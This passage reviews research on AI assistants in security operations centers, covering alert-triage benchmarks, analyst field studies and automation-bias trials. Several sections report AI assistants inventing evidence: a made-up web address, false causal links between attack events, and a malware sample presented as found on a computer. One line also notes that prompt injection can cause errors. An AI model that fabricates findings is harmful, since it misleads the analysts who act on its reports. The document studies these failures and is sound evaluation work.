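*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) describes SIABench, a benchmark with 229 questions about 25 incidents. Models receive files such as network recordings and copies of a computer's memory. In a separate triage task, they sort 135 alerts into real and false ones. Of the 11 models tested, recent ones such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 did significantly better than their predecessors, especially on complex incidents, but still left "a lot of room for improvement".

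*ExCyTIn-Bench*, by Wu, Velazco and colleagues (2025), requires the model to find the evidence itself. The model starts from one alert and queries 57 tables of logs from a fictional company to answer a question, such as which account an attacker used later. A right answer scores 1, and a wrong answer can get partial credit for intermediate steps. Among 19 models, Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest average score, 0.606, followed by GPT-5.1 with 0.582.

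GPT-4.1, the model behind the main ALERT-BENCH results, scored only 0.338 on ExCyTIn-Bench, so an assistant built on a newer model would probably miss fewer attacks than the five designs did. The size of the improvement is unknown, because ExCyTIn-Bench tests whether a model can answer questions about a known attack, not whether it can spot one among benign alerts.

### Errors in what the assistant reports

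An assistant can be right that an attack took place and still describe it badly. This matters when someone acts on the report, for example by blocking every address it lists.

**AI agents can list harmless items as malicious.** In *LEGION*, Amouyal, Glick and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 74 attack scenarios hidden in the logs of simulated companies, alongside innocent activity that looked suspicious, such as logins by travelling employees. The agents found 82% to 88% of the addresses and domains that were part of the attack, but only 61% to 72% of those they listed were part of it. Blocking everything on such a list would disrupt legitimate work. All the researchers work for Legion Security, which has a commercial interest in the subject, although these results do not make AI agents look good.

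**Models can miss malicious items that look ordinary.** *A SoK for SoCs* (2026) gave three language models the raw log of a malware sample's behaviour and asked them for the files, settings and network addresses involved. The models found only 25% to 31% of the 1,472 items labelled by experts or in reference data. They tended to overlook mundane items, such as files that the malware had changed in legitimate software's folders. The models read each log in a single pass. An agent that could trace a file back to the program that changed it might do better.

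AI models can find evidence of an attack without citing it in their reports. In *APTInvestBench*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) had eleven models investigate long, stealthy intrusions and cite log records for their findings. On average, the models retrieved enough evidence to support 44.3% of the attacker's actions that the logs could reveal, but the records they cited supported only 25.0%. An analyst who checked the citations would therefore see only part of the evidence the models had found.

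An agent may invent a causal link between two real events, producing a convincing but false account of the attack. An analyst who checks only whether each event happened would miss this error. *HunterAgent* (2026) reports that invented attack paths fell from 61.5% to 6.4% when a fixed program checked each of the language model's proposed links against the surviving logs.

Attackers can also cause errors deliberately, through prompt injection.

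### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

Reliability varies widely with the type and length of the attack. On ExCyTIn-Bench, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.825 on an attack that took over a business email account but 0.491 on an intrusion that the attacker controlled manually. In ALERT-BENCH, Direct-Prompt caught 68% of alerts from an attacker guessing web addresses but at most 50% of those from a scan for weaknesses in WordPress, a common program for running websites. Agents in LEGION found at least 95% of attack events when the attack lasted minutes or hours, but 82% to 86% when it lasted days.

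The assistant's design matters too, as does the model inside it. When Tsegai and colleagues ran AIDA with other models on the 300-alert subset, its miss rate ranged from zero to 91%:

| Model inside AIDA | Miss rate | Escalated alerts that were attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma4 31B | 0% | 64% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 7% | 98% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24% | 58% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 39% | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 91% | 10% |

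The number at the end of each name is the model's size in billions of parameters, which is a poor predictor of the results. The smallest model did worst, but one almost as small did better overall than models many times its size. A SOC's assistant may therefore change substantially when the supplier replaces the underlying model, even if the interface looks the same.

Evidence from production alerts also suggests that a system's design affects its error rate. In *CORTEX*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2025), some of whom work for a security company, compared a single tool-using agent with a group of specialised agents that follow written checks for each kind of alert. The group's error rate was 14.2%, compared with 24.9% for the single agent, but its median time per alert was 152 seconds rather than 45. The researchers call this error rate a false-positive rate but define it over alerts that the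 system judged to need no action. Taken literally, that would make it the share of benign verdicts that were wrong, which is a much more dangerous error than a false alarm. A SOC comparing products would need to know which of these two errors a supplier is reporting.

The assistant can also fail because it lacks local knowledge. Three of ALERT-BENCH's attack alerts rest on log lines that also occur in benign activity, identical except for the time and a process number. The assistant can't reach a verdict from such a line alone, so it needs other information. Tsegai and colleagues suggest giving it records of account roles, the purpose of each machine and approved maintenance. But some of what analysts know isn't written down, such as the university analysts' knowledge that their students often set up tunnels.

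Published benchmarks cannot measure how often an assistant is wrong about a particular SOC's alerts, and field studies are scarce. Ndichu and colleagues reviewed 87 core studies of AI for alert screening and found that only a small subset had production or field evidence. Deason and colleagues expect organisations to want test sets drawn from their own data. Until a SOC has one, an analyst who knows her assistant missed 3.1% of attacks in a published test still doesn't know how often it is wrong about the tunnel alerts in her queue.

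## How do analysts use the recommendations in daily work?

Researchers who have followed analysts at work report that the analysts mostly keep the evidence an AI assistant gathers but decide for themselves what it means. None of these field studies checked whether the analysts' final decisions were right, so the findings show how much analysts rely on AI, and for what, but not whether they rely on it in the right cases.

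### What analysts kept at the university SOC

The most detailed record comes from the university SOC where Banstola and colleagues tried the Companion, their read-only assistant, during the last four months of their fieldwork. They gave it only to analysts the SOC's managers considered experienced, to reduce the risk that wrong information in a draft would go unnoticed. Six of these analysts used it on 108 tickets (a ticket is the SOC's record of an alert), and three of them handled 100 of those.

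Analysts close each ticket by filing a report, which the researchers compared with the Companion's draft. Analysts kept some or all of the draft's text on 98 tickets (91%), including 35 where they kept the whole draft essentially word for word. Their verdict matched the Companion's on only 72 tickets (67%), and they kept its proposed action on 74 (69%). On the other 34, they deleted the proposed action and recommended none. They still typically kept most of the text on those tickets, with a median overlap between draft and report of 94%, compared with 97% where they kept the action.

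Analysts rejected the Companion's recommended action in almost a third of cases, though they kept nearly all of its text. A SOC that measured only how much of the text ended up in its reports would miss these rejections. An assistant with production access might have isolated machines or blocked traffic that the analysts wanted left alone. The 34 deleted actions somewhat overstate this danger, since the Companion sometimes proposed only further investigation, and in two cases the action had already happened. Still, because the Companion could not act on its own recommendations, an analyst could stop a bad one by deleting a sentence.

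### Which verdicts they changed

The totals that Banstola and colleagues publish are enough to work out how each verdict fared:

| Companion's verdict | Tickets | Analyst filed benign | Analyst filed uncertain | Analyst filed malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain | 40 | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious | 30 | 7 | 1 | 22 |

Analysts changed 36 verdicts, and 34 of the changes made the alert look less serious. They accepted all 38 benign verdicts.

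Analysts could have missed an attack by relying on the Companion too much, if they agreed when it marked an attack benign, or too little, if they downgraded an alert it had correctly marked malicious. In both cases, the SOC would have closed the alert and the attacker would have stayed. Nobody knows whether this happened, because no independent analyst reinvestigated the tickets. The analysts may well have been right to accept all 38 benign verdicts, but we can't infer much from this about how carefully they checked them. Successful attacks are so rare that an assistant that marked every alert benign would usually make no mistakes on 38 alerts.

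Local knowledge explains many of the downgrades. Of the 26 uncertain verdicts that became benign, 15 were the tunnel alerts that analysts closed because students there often set up tunnels. That is a good reason to think any one tunnel is probably harmless, but an attacker's tunnel on the same network would raise the same alert, and analysts would dismiss it for the same reason. Under the threshold worked out earlier, closing these alerts unchecked makes sense only if attacks account for less than about 2% of them, and the analysts could only estimate that share.

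On seven tickets the Companion's verdict was malicious and the analyst's was benign. Banstola and colleagues consider the Companion clearly wrong on one of them. A computer had contacted a harmless service that tells visitors their internet address, and the alert fired because some data-stealing malware also uses such services. As background, the alert linked to a page about one sample of that malware. The Companion reported the sample as though it had been found on the computer, although nothing connected the two.

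The other six were judgement calls. In four, the firewall had already blocked incoming traffic that matched a known attack pattern but came from an address with a clean reputation. The Companion gave more weight to the pattern, while the analysts closed the tickets as benign because the traffic had not got through. Arguably, the Companion's verdict was about whether the traffic was hostile, and the analysts' was about whether anyone still had to act. A SOC that hasn't settled which of these a verdict should mean will count such disagreements as errors and misjudge how reliable its assistant is.

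Analysts also deleted the Companion's stated uncertainty on 26 tickets and filed a benign verdict. They may have had good grounds to be sure, but a colleague who opened the ticket later would see no sign that the evidence had been inconclusive. The deletions would also distort any later scoring of the Companion against closed tickets. If one of the 26 alerts was an attack, the ticket would still record it as benign, and the Companion's caution would look like a mistake.

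### What changed after the screenshots

Analysts at first ran only three tickets through the Companion in more than four weeks. This early version reported its search results as text, which analysts were unwilling to accept even though it was correct. One insisted on repeating the searches by hand, which used up the time the Companion was supposed to save.

On May 28, 2026, the Companion began attaching screenshots of the original sources, such as a threat-intelligence service's page about an address. The researchers saw analysts become much more willing to use the Companion. The remaining 105 tickets all date from after the change. Over the last four weeks of the usage record, the Companion handled 47.9% of the SOC's tickets.

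Screenshots helped because analysts could check a claim without redoing the search. A separate program captured the pages, and the language model wrote only text, so it could have invented a search result but not a screenshot of one. Analysts also attached screenshots to the reports they wrote themselves. They kept at least some of the Companion's screenshots on 95 of the 105 later tickets. They added at least one image of their own on 51 of all 108 tickets, which suggests they did some of their own investigating on about half.

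It is hard to say how much of the growth in use came from the screenshots, because analysts were also getting used to the Companion and writing their own instructions for it, and in July the researchers added a new default report layout. The median overlap between draft and report rose from 50% to 96.7%, but the 50% comes from three tickets, and Banstola and colleagues treat the comparison as descriptive only.

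A screenshot proves that a source contained certain information, but not that the information is relevant. In the data-stealing malware case, the page about the sample was real, but connecting it with this particular computer was a mistake. An analyst who used a screenshot only to confirm that the page existed would have missed the error.

### Does this ease the worry about over-trust?

Banstola and colleagues write that their observations "seem to alleviate this concern" that analysts will trust AI without verifying it. Their best single piece of evidence is that an analyst caught a web address the Companion had invented by asking where it had come from. The Companion's draft on a tunnel alert listed the address as suspicious, though it appeared neither in the alert nor in any search result. The address fitted the pattern the alert described, and nothing in the draft distinguished it from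 a real finding. The researchers, who had the raw search results for every ticket, recorded no other fabrication, so analysts caught the only one found. One case is too few to estimate how often analysts would catch fabrications.

Analysts showed other signs of attention. On 12 tickets, they filled in details that the Companion's searches had not found, such as which device or user was involved. They also deleted 34 recommendations, so they did not accept everything.

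However, the conditions favoured caution. The analysts had all worked there for at least six months, and the researchers had told them to treat the output as decision support. Management had not formally approved the Companion, so the analysts used it at their own risk. The people who built it worked beside them. The analysts also chose which alerts to give it, and may have chosen ones where they already knew roughly what answer to expect. Banstola and colleagues wonder whether trust would change if a SOC officially adopted such a system.

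Analysts may already have been growing less cautious. Near the end of the study, the analyst who had used the Companion most said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." That could be sensible if the Companion was reliable and the analyst still checked its work. Analysts also rarely questioned it directly. They sent another message after the opening request on only 17 of the 108 tickets. But they could read its steps without asking, and they restarted the investigation on 14 tickets.

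The study also claims that analysts became more comfortable with the output the more they shaped the Companion's behaviour. When an analyst had written the Companion's instructions, the median overlap between draft and report was 98.2%, compared with 69.8% under the original default instructions. But analysts used those instructions partly to set the report's layout, and a draft in an analyst's preferred layout will look more like the report she files whether or not she trusts its verdict more. Analysts who already liked the Companion may also have been more likely to write instructions.

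The study suggests that analysts in this group probably didn't over-trust the assistant to the point of pasting in its text without reading it. It can't show whether they accepted wrong verdicts, because the researchers had neither the correct answer for each alert nor the analyst's own verdict from before she read the draft. Controlled experiments, covered in the next section, can supply both.

### Asking for explanations at eSentire

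Analysts can hand over part of a decision to an AI without asking it for a verdict. In *LLMs in the SOC*, Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025) studied 45 analysts at eSentire, which monitors other organisations' systems for attacks. Between May 2023 and March 2024, the analysts sent 3,090 queries to OpenAI's GPT-4 language model. They used it as a chatbot that couldn't search the internet or the SOC's systems, and company rules barred them from giving it confidential data.

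About 31% of the queries concerned computer commands, usually ones an analyst had come across and wanted explained. Another 22% asked for help with writing, such as rewording an incident description, and 11% were about code. Typical requests were "what does [x] do" and "make this better". Most conversations were short, and three quarters of the multi-step ones lasted only two or three queries. Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts used the model to make sense of evidence and made the important decisions themselves. CSIRO's *AI cybersecurity study*, an account of the project from the Australian research agency, also says that analysts preferred evidence and context that supported their own decisions.

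The setup partly explains this result. GPT-4 had no access to the logs around an alert, so it was poorly equipped to give a verdict, and analysts had little reason to ask for one. They might behave differently with an assistant that investigates alerts itself.

An explanation can also determine an analyst's verdict on an alert. Singh and colleagues found that when analysts asked about a command, GPT-4 often pointed out suspicious behaviour, described the risks and recommended what to do next. If it wrongly described an attacker's command as routine maintenance, the analyst might close the alert as a result, and the logs would record only that she had asked what the command did. Singh and colleagues did not assess whether the answers were correct, so their study doesn't show whether or how often this happened.

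Use grew from fewer than 10 queries a day in the first months to more than 30 in early 2024, but it varied widely between analysts. One analyst sent about 600 queries, while 34 of the 45 were light users. The logs don't record why. Some of the 34 may have distrusted the answers, and others may have already known what most commands do. CSIRO plans a follow-up that combines two years of logs with analysts' own descriptions of their use, which could help separate these groups.

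### The fear of missed attacks

Practitioners worry a great deal about over-reliance. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 people who worked in SOCs at 17 organisations, including analysts, engineers and heads of security. All had used language models. When asked to rate five risks, including invented information and leaks of sensitive data, they rated over-reliance highest in almost every interview.

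The main concern was missing an attack. One head of security said, "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks." Analysts have long complained that false alarms waste their time, but if they hand more decisions to an AI system and stop checking its work, the more dangerous error is an attack that the system marks benign.

A SOC manager expected analysts to hand over decisions to a language model gradually, without anyone choosing to do so. In the manager's account, people find that the model works well in everyday life, so they begin to trust it at work. One day they skip a review because that is easier, and nothing goes wrong. They skip it again, and eventually the model is making more and more of the decisions. Other participants blamed time pressure, exhaustion, inexperience and wrong explanations that sound persuasive. Some also thought analysts feel less responsible for a decision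 they share with a machine.

A few participants admitted that they did not always check the model's output. The true number could be higher, since people may be reluctant to tell an interviewer that they skip checks. But the interviewers listed over-reliance among the risks and defined it, which may have made it seem more pressing. The interviews are good evidence of what worries practitioners and how they think over-reliance develops, but not of how common it is.

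People use these systems despite their worries. Many participants were keen to adopt them, often because they felt that competitors and attackers left them no choice. *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break* (Nath, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed what security practitioners write about language models on Reddit. According to Banstola and colleagues, that study also found substantial use alongside concern about reliability.

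Most of the people Thurner and colleagues interviewed wanted language models to err on the side of false alarms and leave the final check to a person. This makes sense because a missed attack does far more harm than an unnecessary investigation, but it works only if people keep taking the warnings seriously. At the university, the Companion marked 70 of the 108 tickets uncertain or malicious, and analysts closed 33 of those as benign. An analyst who overrules nearly half of an assistant's warnings may come to expect them to be wrong, and then dismiss one that is right.

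Participants disagreed about inexperienced analysts. Some argued that only experts can reliably spot errors in a model's output, while others thought that junior staff benefit from it most. The university researchers avoided the problem by giving the Companion only to experienced people, so their study provides almost no evidence about how junior analysts would fare. Most SOCs will probably want junior analysts to use the assistant too, since they do much of the triage.

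### Why analysts leave AI unused

Under-reliance is harder to detect than over-reliance because an analyst who ignores an assistant leaves little trace. Good judgement is also easily mistaken for under-reliance, since an analyst who refuses to use a bad tool is well calibrated.

Many of the refusals that Thurner and colleagues heard about were probably justified. One analyst had tried a language model for triage and found its answers too generic for customers' systems. A SOC manager's model kept flagging the organisation's nightly backups as possible data theft because they were large encrypted transfers and it had no information that they were scheduled. Participants generally rated incident analysis as not yet feasible, though about half blamed their own SOCs for not giving the model enough context. Models also improved considerably during the interview period, from January 2025 to April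 2026, so someone who gave up on a chatbot in early 2025 may now be rejecting a much better assistant.

Analysts can come to accept tools they first rejected, as a field study at a multinational company shows. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, 2026) describes how two doctoral students joined the company's SOC for six months and built language-model tools with its analysts. One tool wrote search queries for the SIEM. Its first version drew almost entirely on examples from the SIEM supplier's website and couldn't take in the details of a particular alert, so it filled queries with generic or invented values. Analysts pointed this out and hardly adopted the tool.

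The students then added a box where analysts could paste the relevant logs, and asked them for examples from their own investigations. The analysts were busy and contributed few until the SOC's director told them to. After that, the queries improved and analysts used the tool more. Their early rejection had been a fair response to poor output, which the students could not have fixed by treating it as general distrust of AI and offering training or reassurance.

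Restrictions on access also held back one of the tools, which was meant to find computers that had stopped reporting to the company's security platform, a gap that an attacker could use. The tool had to fetch data from internal systems itself to save analysts any real work, but the company's AI governance team had not approved that. Analysts kept using a slower version and entered the data by hand. This restriction was on reading data, which is separate from withholding production access. An assistant can be useful without permission to change anything, but it must be able to read the right records. If a SOC blocks both, its analysts may never use the assistant enough to learn how far to trust it.

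According to Hahn and colleagues, the analysts treated the tools' output as provisional. They considered whether they could inspect a result quickly, whether similar questions got similar answers, and whether checking the result took longer than the tool saved. If checking takes longer than doing the work by hand, ignoring the tool is more efficient, however accurate it is. The Companion had the same problem before screenshots were added.

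One new recruit at the company regularly began investigations with another of the tools, which drafts an account of how an incident happened. The recruit thought it could help train other newcomers. It might, but beginners who start from the model's account of the cause may find it hard to think of another. The study has no controlled comparison of analysts' performance with and without the tools, so it can't show which effect is stronger.

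Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues report in *Non-Disruptive Disruption* that a month after the students left, two of the three analysts they asked said the tools were still in use. They also cite an earlier study of a deployed security tool with built-in explanations. Analysts made little use of it, and it did not make them more accurate, so explanations alone may not overcome under-reliance.

The main loss from leaving a good assistant unused is time. At the university, the Companion's two heaviest users closed tickets in a median of 9.9 and 7.6 minutes. Before they had it, they estimated that the work took 10 to 20 minutes and about 15 minutes by hand, respectively. The third regular user took a median of 20.6 minutes, against an estimate of 8 for a routine ticket and 20 to 30 for a complex one. Banstola and colleagues put the overall saving at 30% to 50%, but that figure relies on the analysts'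 own estimates, and they may have chosen tickets that suited the Companion. If the figure is roughly right, an analyst who refuses such help, or repeats all of its searches, gets through far fewer alerts.

Banning AI altogether may not prevent over-reliance. The same head of security who spoke of missed attacks told Thurner and colleagues that employees had forwarded company data to their private email accounts to paste it into ChatGPT. When analysts get advice this way, the SOC has no record of the advice or whether they followed it.

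## How strong is automation bias among security analysts?

In controlled experiments, researchers can measure how often analysts accept a wrong verdict by making the assistant wrong on purpose. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), from Microsoft, is the most informative such experiment with professional analysts. When the AI agent wrongly called a phishing email benign, 46% of the analysts who saw its verdict missed the attack, compared with 17% of analysts who worked without the agent. Whether that counts as bias depends partly on how much harm a missed attack does.

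### Omission and commission errors

Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error. An omission error means missing a problem because the automated system did not flag it. Suppose the assistant marks the Cloudflare tunnel alert benign, and the analyst closes it without noticing in the logs that the laptop sent several gigabytes of files through the tunnel overnight. A commission error means acting on wrong automated advice despite evidence against it. Suppose the assistant calls the employee's foreign login malicious and proposes disabling her account, and the analyst does so even though the ticket includes her approved travel request. Withholding production access from the assistant prevents neither error, because the analyst is the one who closes the alert or disables the account.

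The terms "omission error" and "commission error" fit older warning systems best, because those either raised an alarm or stayed silent. An assistant that writes "benign" and gives its reasons is also offering advice, so an analyst who follows it and misses an attack has arguably made both errors at once. It is more useful for a SOC to count this as an omission error, because the result is an attack that nobody is investigating.

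Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments on automation bias and on complacency, which means monitoring an automated system less closely than it needs. Complacency appeared when people were doing several tasks at once and the manual ones competed with the automated one for attention, as happens in most SOC shifts. They trace automation bias partly to attention as well, so an analyst may err because she barely looked at the evidence rather than because she weighed it badly.

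Experience and training offer limited protection against complacency and automation bias. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that both affect experts as well as beginners, that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and that training or instructions do not prevent automation bias. Teams are susceptible too, so a second analyst who sees the same verdict may make the same mistake. Training could still make such errors less common, but a warning in a SOC's induction course is unlikely to eliminate them.

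Concern about automation bias in security operations centers (SOCs) predates language-model assistants. In *Automation Bias and Complacency in Security Operation Centers*, Tilbury and Flowerday (2024) reviewed 48 articles about earlier kinds of automation, such as tools that group related alerts or rank them by urgency. They warned that more automation raises the risk that analysts stop looking for evidence that confirms or contradicts its output. In *Humans and Automation* (2024), they add that analysts have reported missing, ignoring and failing to act on critical alerts. Those reports don't show how much automation bias contributes, since overloaded analysts will miss alerts whether or not they trust their tools. Another of their papers, *The Rationality of Automation Bias in Security Operation Centers* (2024), lists training in automated systems among four factors that should reduce the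 bias, but the older experiments don't justify that much optimism.

### Microsoft's phishing trial

Employees report suspicious emails to their SOC, and most of these emails turn out to be harmless. Microsoft sells an agent that sorts the reports into malicious and benign. Bono, who works for Microsoft, recruited 167 security analysts from outside the company and gave each of them 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported. The analysts had screenshots, the text of each message and lists of its links, and had to call every email malicious or benign. He assigned them at random to three groups:

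- **Control (52 analysts):** They saw the emails in random order, with no mention of AI.
- **Aware (56 analysts):** They saw the agent's verdict on each email and could open a short explanation. The emails that the agent called malicious came first.
- **Blind (59 analysts):** They saw the emails in the same order as the Aware group, but without verdicts, explanations or any mention of AI.

The agent had judged every email in the collection correctly, so Bono planted errors for analysts to catch by reversing some verdicts and attaching plausible explanations. For example, a phishing email that posed as a message from Microsoft 365 got the explanation that the agent had written for a genuine Microsoft 365 email. Each analyst's 25 emails included one attack labeled benign and one benign email labeled malicious. The verdicts on the other 23 (four attacks and 19 benign emails) were correct.

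| Email | Agent's verdict | Aware analysts who got it wrong | Controls who got it wrong | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Malicious | 12% | 18% | No |
| Benign | Benign | 14% | 35% | Yes |
| Benign | Malicious (planted error) | 54% | 48% | No |
| Attack | Benign (planted error) | 46% | 17% | Yes |

Correct benign verdicts helped analysts a great deal, but wrong ones made them much more likely to miss an attack. About 83% of controls caught the attack that the agent supposedly missed, compared with 54% of the Aware group. If the verdict only swayed people towards agreeing with it, about a third of those who would have caught the attack by themselves missed it.

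The size of the effect is uncertain because each analyst saw only one planted miss. The percentages correspond to about 26 of 56 Aware analysts and 9 of 52 controls, so the true difference could plausibly be from about 12 to 46 percentage points. Some of the difference may also come from the order of the emails. The Aware group saw the planted miss somewhere in a run of 20 emails marked benign, after all the malicious verdicts, while controls saw it at a random point. The Blind group had the same order without the verdicts, so its results could have helped separate the effect of the order from the effect of the verdicts, but Bono's published breakdown of these errors omits that group.

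Planted errors may also differ from real ones. These attacks were all emails the agent had recognised, so they were probably easier than the ones it misses in practice. Analysts working alone might miss many of the harder ones too, in which case a wrong verdict would reduce their accuracy by less.

### Why the paper denies rubber-stamping

Bono reports in the abstract that analysts "were not prone to rubber-stamping the agent's malicious verdicts". The figures are consistent with this claim, which covers only malicious verdicts. Analysts who saw a wrong malicious verdict agreed with it 54% of the time, but controls made the same mistake unprompted 48% of the time. Aware analysts also spent 53% longer on malicious emails than controls did, which suggests they were investigating rather than just clicking through.

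Analysts deferred to the agent only when it classified an email as benign. The paper states that they are less diligent about these emails, and benign verdicts matter most to a SOC. Reading the abstract as a general finding about automation bias would therefore be badly misleading.

The trial's groups were so small that it could have missed a substantial effect. The six-point difference on wrong malicious verdicts is compatible with anything from a 13-point reduction in errors to a 25-point increase. The five benign emails that Bono used for these planted errors also seem to have looked unusually suspicious, since controls wrongly called them malicious 48% of the time, compared with 35% for other benign emails. A wrong verdict might have changed more minds about an email that looked innocent.

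### Bias or sensible deference?

Following advice can be reasonable even when the advice turns out to be wrong. Bono told the Aware group that about 80% of the agent's malicious verdicts and 95% of its benign verdicts were correct, and both figures were accurate for the emails they saw. Analysts earned four points for catching an attack and one for clearing a benign email. An analyst who had a benign verdict and no evidence of her own was therefore better off agreeing, for an expected 0.95 points, than calling the email malicious, for an expected 0.2.

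Analysts could also find their own evidence of an attack, but it was too weak for the Aware group's misses to be clear signs of bias. Controls called 83% of these attacks malicious, but also 35% of ordinary benign emails, so they were only about 2.4 times as likely to flag an attack as a benign email. The odds that a benign verdict was wrong were 1 to 19. Multiplying by 2.4 gives odds of 2.4 to 19, or a probability of about 11%. Under the trial's scoring, calling an email malicious improves the expected score only when the chance of an attack is above 20%. An analyst who found an email suspicious, but was no better than a typical control at spotting attacks, would therefore still have done better to accept the agent's benign verdict.

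The ideal analyst would have overridden the AI's recommendation only on strong evidence, such as a login page hosted on a domain unconnected to the supposed sender. She would have checked the emails for such evidence and usually agreed with the AI anyway.

The published rates are enough to calculate how many points each approach would earn on the 20 emails that the agent called benign, one of which was an attack. The last column uses 50 points instead of the trial's four, based on the invented ratio used earlier to set the threshold for closing an alert.

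| Approach to the 20 benign verdicts | Points if an attack is worth 4 | Points if an attack is worth 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Always agree with the agent | 19.0 | 19.0 |
| Judge as the Aware group did | 18.5 | 43.3 |
| Judge as the controls did | 15.7 | 53.9 |

The Aware group deferred slightly too little by the trial's scoring, because the extra attacks they caught by not deferring earned less than their false alarms lost. The controls' approach is better than the Aware group's when a caught attack is worth more than about 14 times as much as a correctly cleared email. Many SOCs would value a caught attack well above that, and for them, analysts who behaved like the Aware group would be relying on the agent too much.

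Analysts also had a reason to work quickly. Bono ranked them by accuracy and by speed, multiplied the two rankings, and paid the top tenth $85, while most received $35. Skipping the evidence on a probably benign email was a reasonable way to move up the ranking. Real SOCs also reward speed, often without meaning to, by measuring how many tickets analysts close.

The trial can't show whether analysts were making this calculation or had stopped looking. They spent about 24% less time on benign emails than controls did, but the difference was not statistically significant. (The paper reports about two seconds per email, but the unit must be minutes.) A better test would give some analysts four points for each attack and others 50. The 50-point group would check benign verdicts more carefully if analysts were deferring sensibly, but not if they were biased.

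The agent did not make analysts worse overall. Across all 25 emails, the published rates imply that the Aware group caught about as many attacks as controls (about 81% versus 82%) and wrongly flagged fewer benign emails (16% versus 36%). But the Aware group's misses were concentrated among the attacks that the agent also missed. A SOC that uses an analyst mainly to catch the agent's mistakes therefore gets much less protection than the analyst's performance without the agent would suggest.

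### Should people review benign verdicts at all?

Bono concludes that analysts should not be shown emails that the agent considers benign. Because analysts tend to agree with benign verdicts, he argues, showing them these emails takes up their time and does little to protect the organisation. Microsoft's product already closes these emails and leaves analysts only the malicious verdicts. In the trial's headline result, analysts who used the agent found 6.5 times as many attacks per minute as controls, assuming that the agent made no errors. Bono attributes 83% of the improvement to leaving out the benign verdicts.

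Analysts might welcome such a split. *Human-Automation Preferences in Security Operations Centers* (Tilbury and Flowerday, 2025) surveyed 720 analysts and found that they preferred work to be either entirely human or fully automated. They least liked sharing a task with automation, as they would with an assistant that makes recommendations and leaves the decision to a person.

Following Bono's conclusion would hide from analysts every attack the agent misses, and his own figures suggest that reviewing benign verdicts would help more than a little. Suppose the agent catches 80% of attacks, roughly the rate in Microsoft's internal tests. If analysts see only malicious verdicts and confirm 88% of the real attacks among them, the SOC catches about 70% of all attacks. If they also review the benign verdicts and, despite their bias towards agreeing with the agent, catch 54% of the attacks it missed,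 the total rises to about 81%.

That protection takes a lot of analyst time. At the Aware group's pace of 1.8 minutes per benign email, analysts would spend a little over an hour reviewing the trial's mix of emails for each extra attack they caught. It would take around two hours with the mix in Microsoft's random sample of reported emails, where about 12% were malicious, compared with 20% in the trial. Analysts would also wrongly flag about one in seven of the benign emails they reviewed. Two hours might be well spent if it prevents a password theft, or wasted if the analyst could have used the time on alerts that nobody had examined.

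Leaving the agent's benign verdicts unreviewed has risks beyond cost. An attacker who learns how to write emails that the agent clears would face no further check. The employee who reported the email may take its closure to mean that it is safe. And if nobody ever reviews benign verdicts, the SOC cannot tell whether the agent's miss rate is rising. Reviewing a random sample would let the SOC track the miss rate with much less work than a full review, though it would catch only some of the missed attacks.

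Bono's recommendation is therefore reasonable for a phishing agent whose miss rate is low and regularly measured. It may not be reasonable for network alerts, since most of the designs tested in ALERT-BENCH would have buried a large share of the attacks.

### Other experiments with security tasks

The other frequently cited trial of AI-assisted analysts found large benefits, but it was not designed to detect automation bias. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025) reports on analysts who investigated two simulated alerts, either by hand or with a Dropzone AI product. One alert was for unauthorised access to cloud storage and the other was for a series of failed logins. According to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025), the 148 participants were 45% faster with the product on one alert and 61% faster on the other.

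The Alliance advertises 22% to 29% higher accuracy, but Virtualization Review reports scores of 97% against 86% for the cloud storage alert and 85% against 81% for the failed logins, which are relative improvements of about 13% and 5%. The advertised figures may come from a different measure of quality.

Dropzone AI also has a stake in the result. *AI tools boost speed & accuracy for security analysts in SOCs* (Williams, 2025) reports that the company is a corporate member of the Alliance and supported the project, but that the Alliance says the company had no influence on the content or findings. Dropzone AI's advertising page, *Beyond the Hype*, describes the study as both independent and a partnership between the company and the Alliance. The random assignment is still a strength, and nothing suggests that the Alliance made up its results.

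The study concentrated on escalated alerts, where the analyst's job was to confirm a malicious finding, and the published summaries mention no planted errors. Analysts could therefore have scored very well by accepting everything the product told them. The two groups' similar confidence ratings don't show how analysts would have handled a wrong verdict, because people can feel just as sure about a conclusion they accepted as about one they worked out. Virtualization Review nonetheless presents the similar ratings as a sign that analysts were not over-relying on the AI.

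Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, recorded what happened when the AI was wrong, but their participants were not security analysts. In one experiment, 34 people each judged whether six emails were phishing, three alone and three with help from a chatbot. In the other, 24 people with a computer science background each judged four records of network traffic, two alone and two with help. The chatbots ran on Llama 2 and GPT-4, which are now old models.

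People did better with help on both tasks. For network traffic, the share of attacks they caught rose from 59% to 75%, even though GPT-4 alone caught half. Practice may explain some of this gain, because everyone in that experiment worked alone first. For phishing, where the researchers varied the order, the share caught rose from 91% to 94%.

| What the person did | Phishing | Network traffic |
|---|---|---|
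| Switched from a wrong answer to correct advice | 14 | 14 |
| Kept a wrong answer despite correct advice | 8 | 6 |
| Switched from a correct answer to wrong advice | 3 | 5 |

These people had many more chances to ignore good advice than to follow bad advice, because the chatbots were right far more often than they were wrong. The higher total for ignoring good advice therefore doesn't show that people were more prone to that mistake. When they started with a wrong answer and the advice was right, people switched 64% of the time on phishing and 70% on network traffic. Tariq and colleagues do not report how many times people kept a correct answer despite wrong advice, so the equivalent rate for resisting wrong advice can't be calculated. The experiments confirm that wrong advice can lead people to abandon correct judgements about attacks, but they don't show how often this happens.

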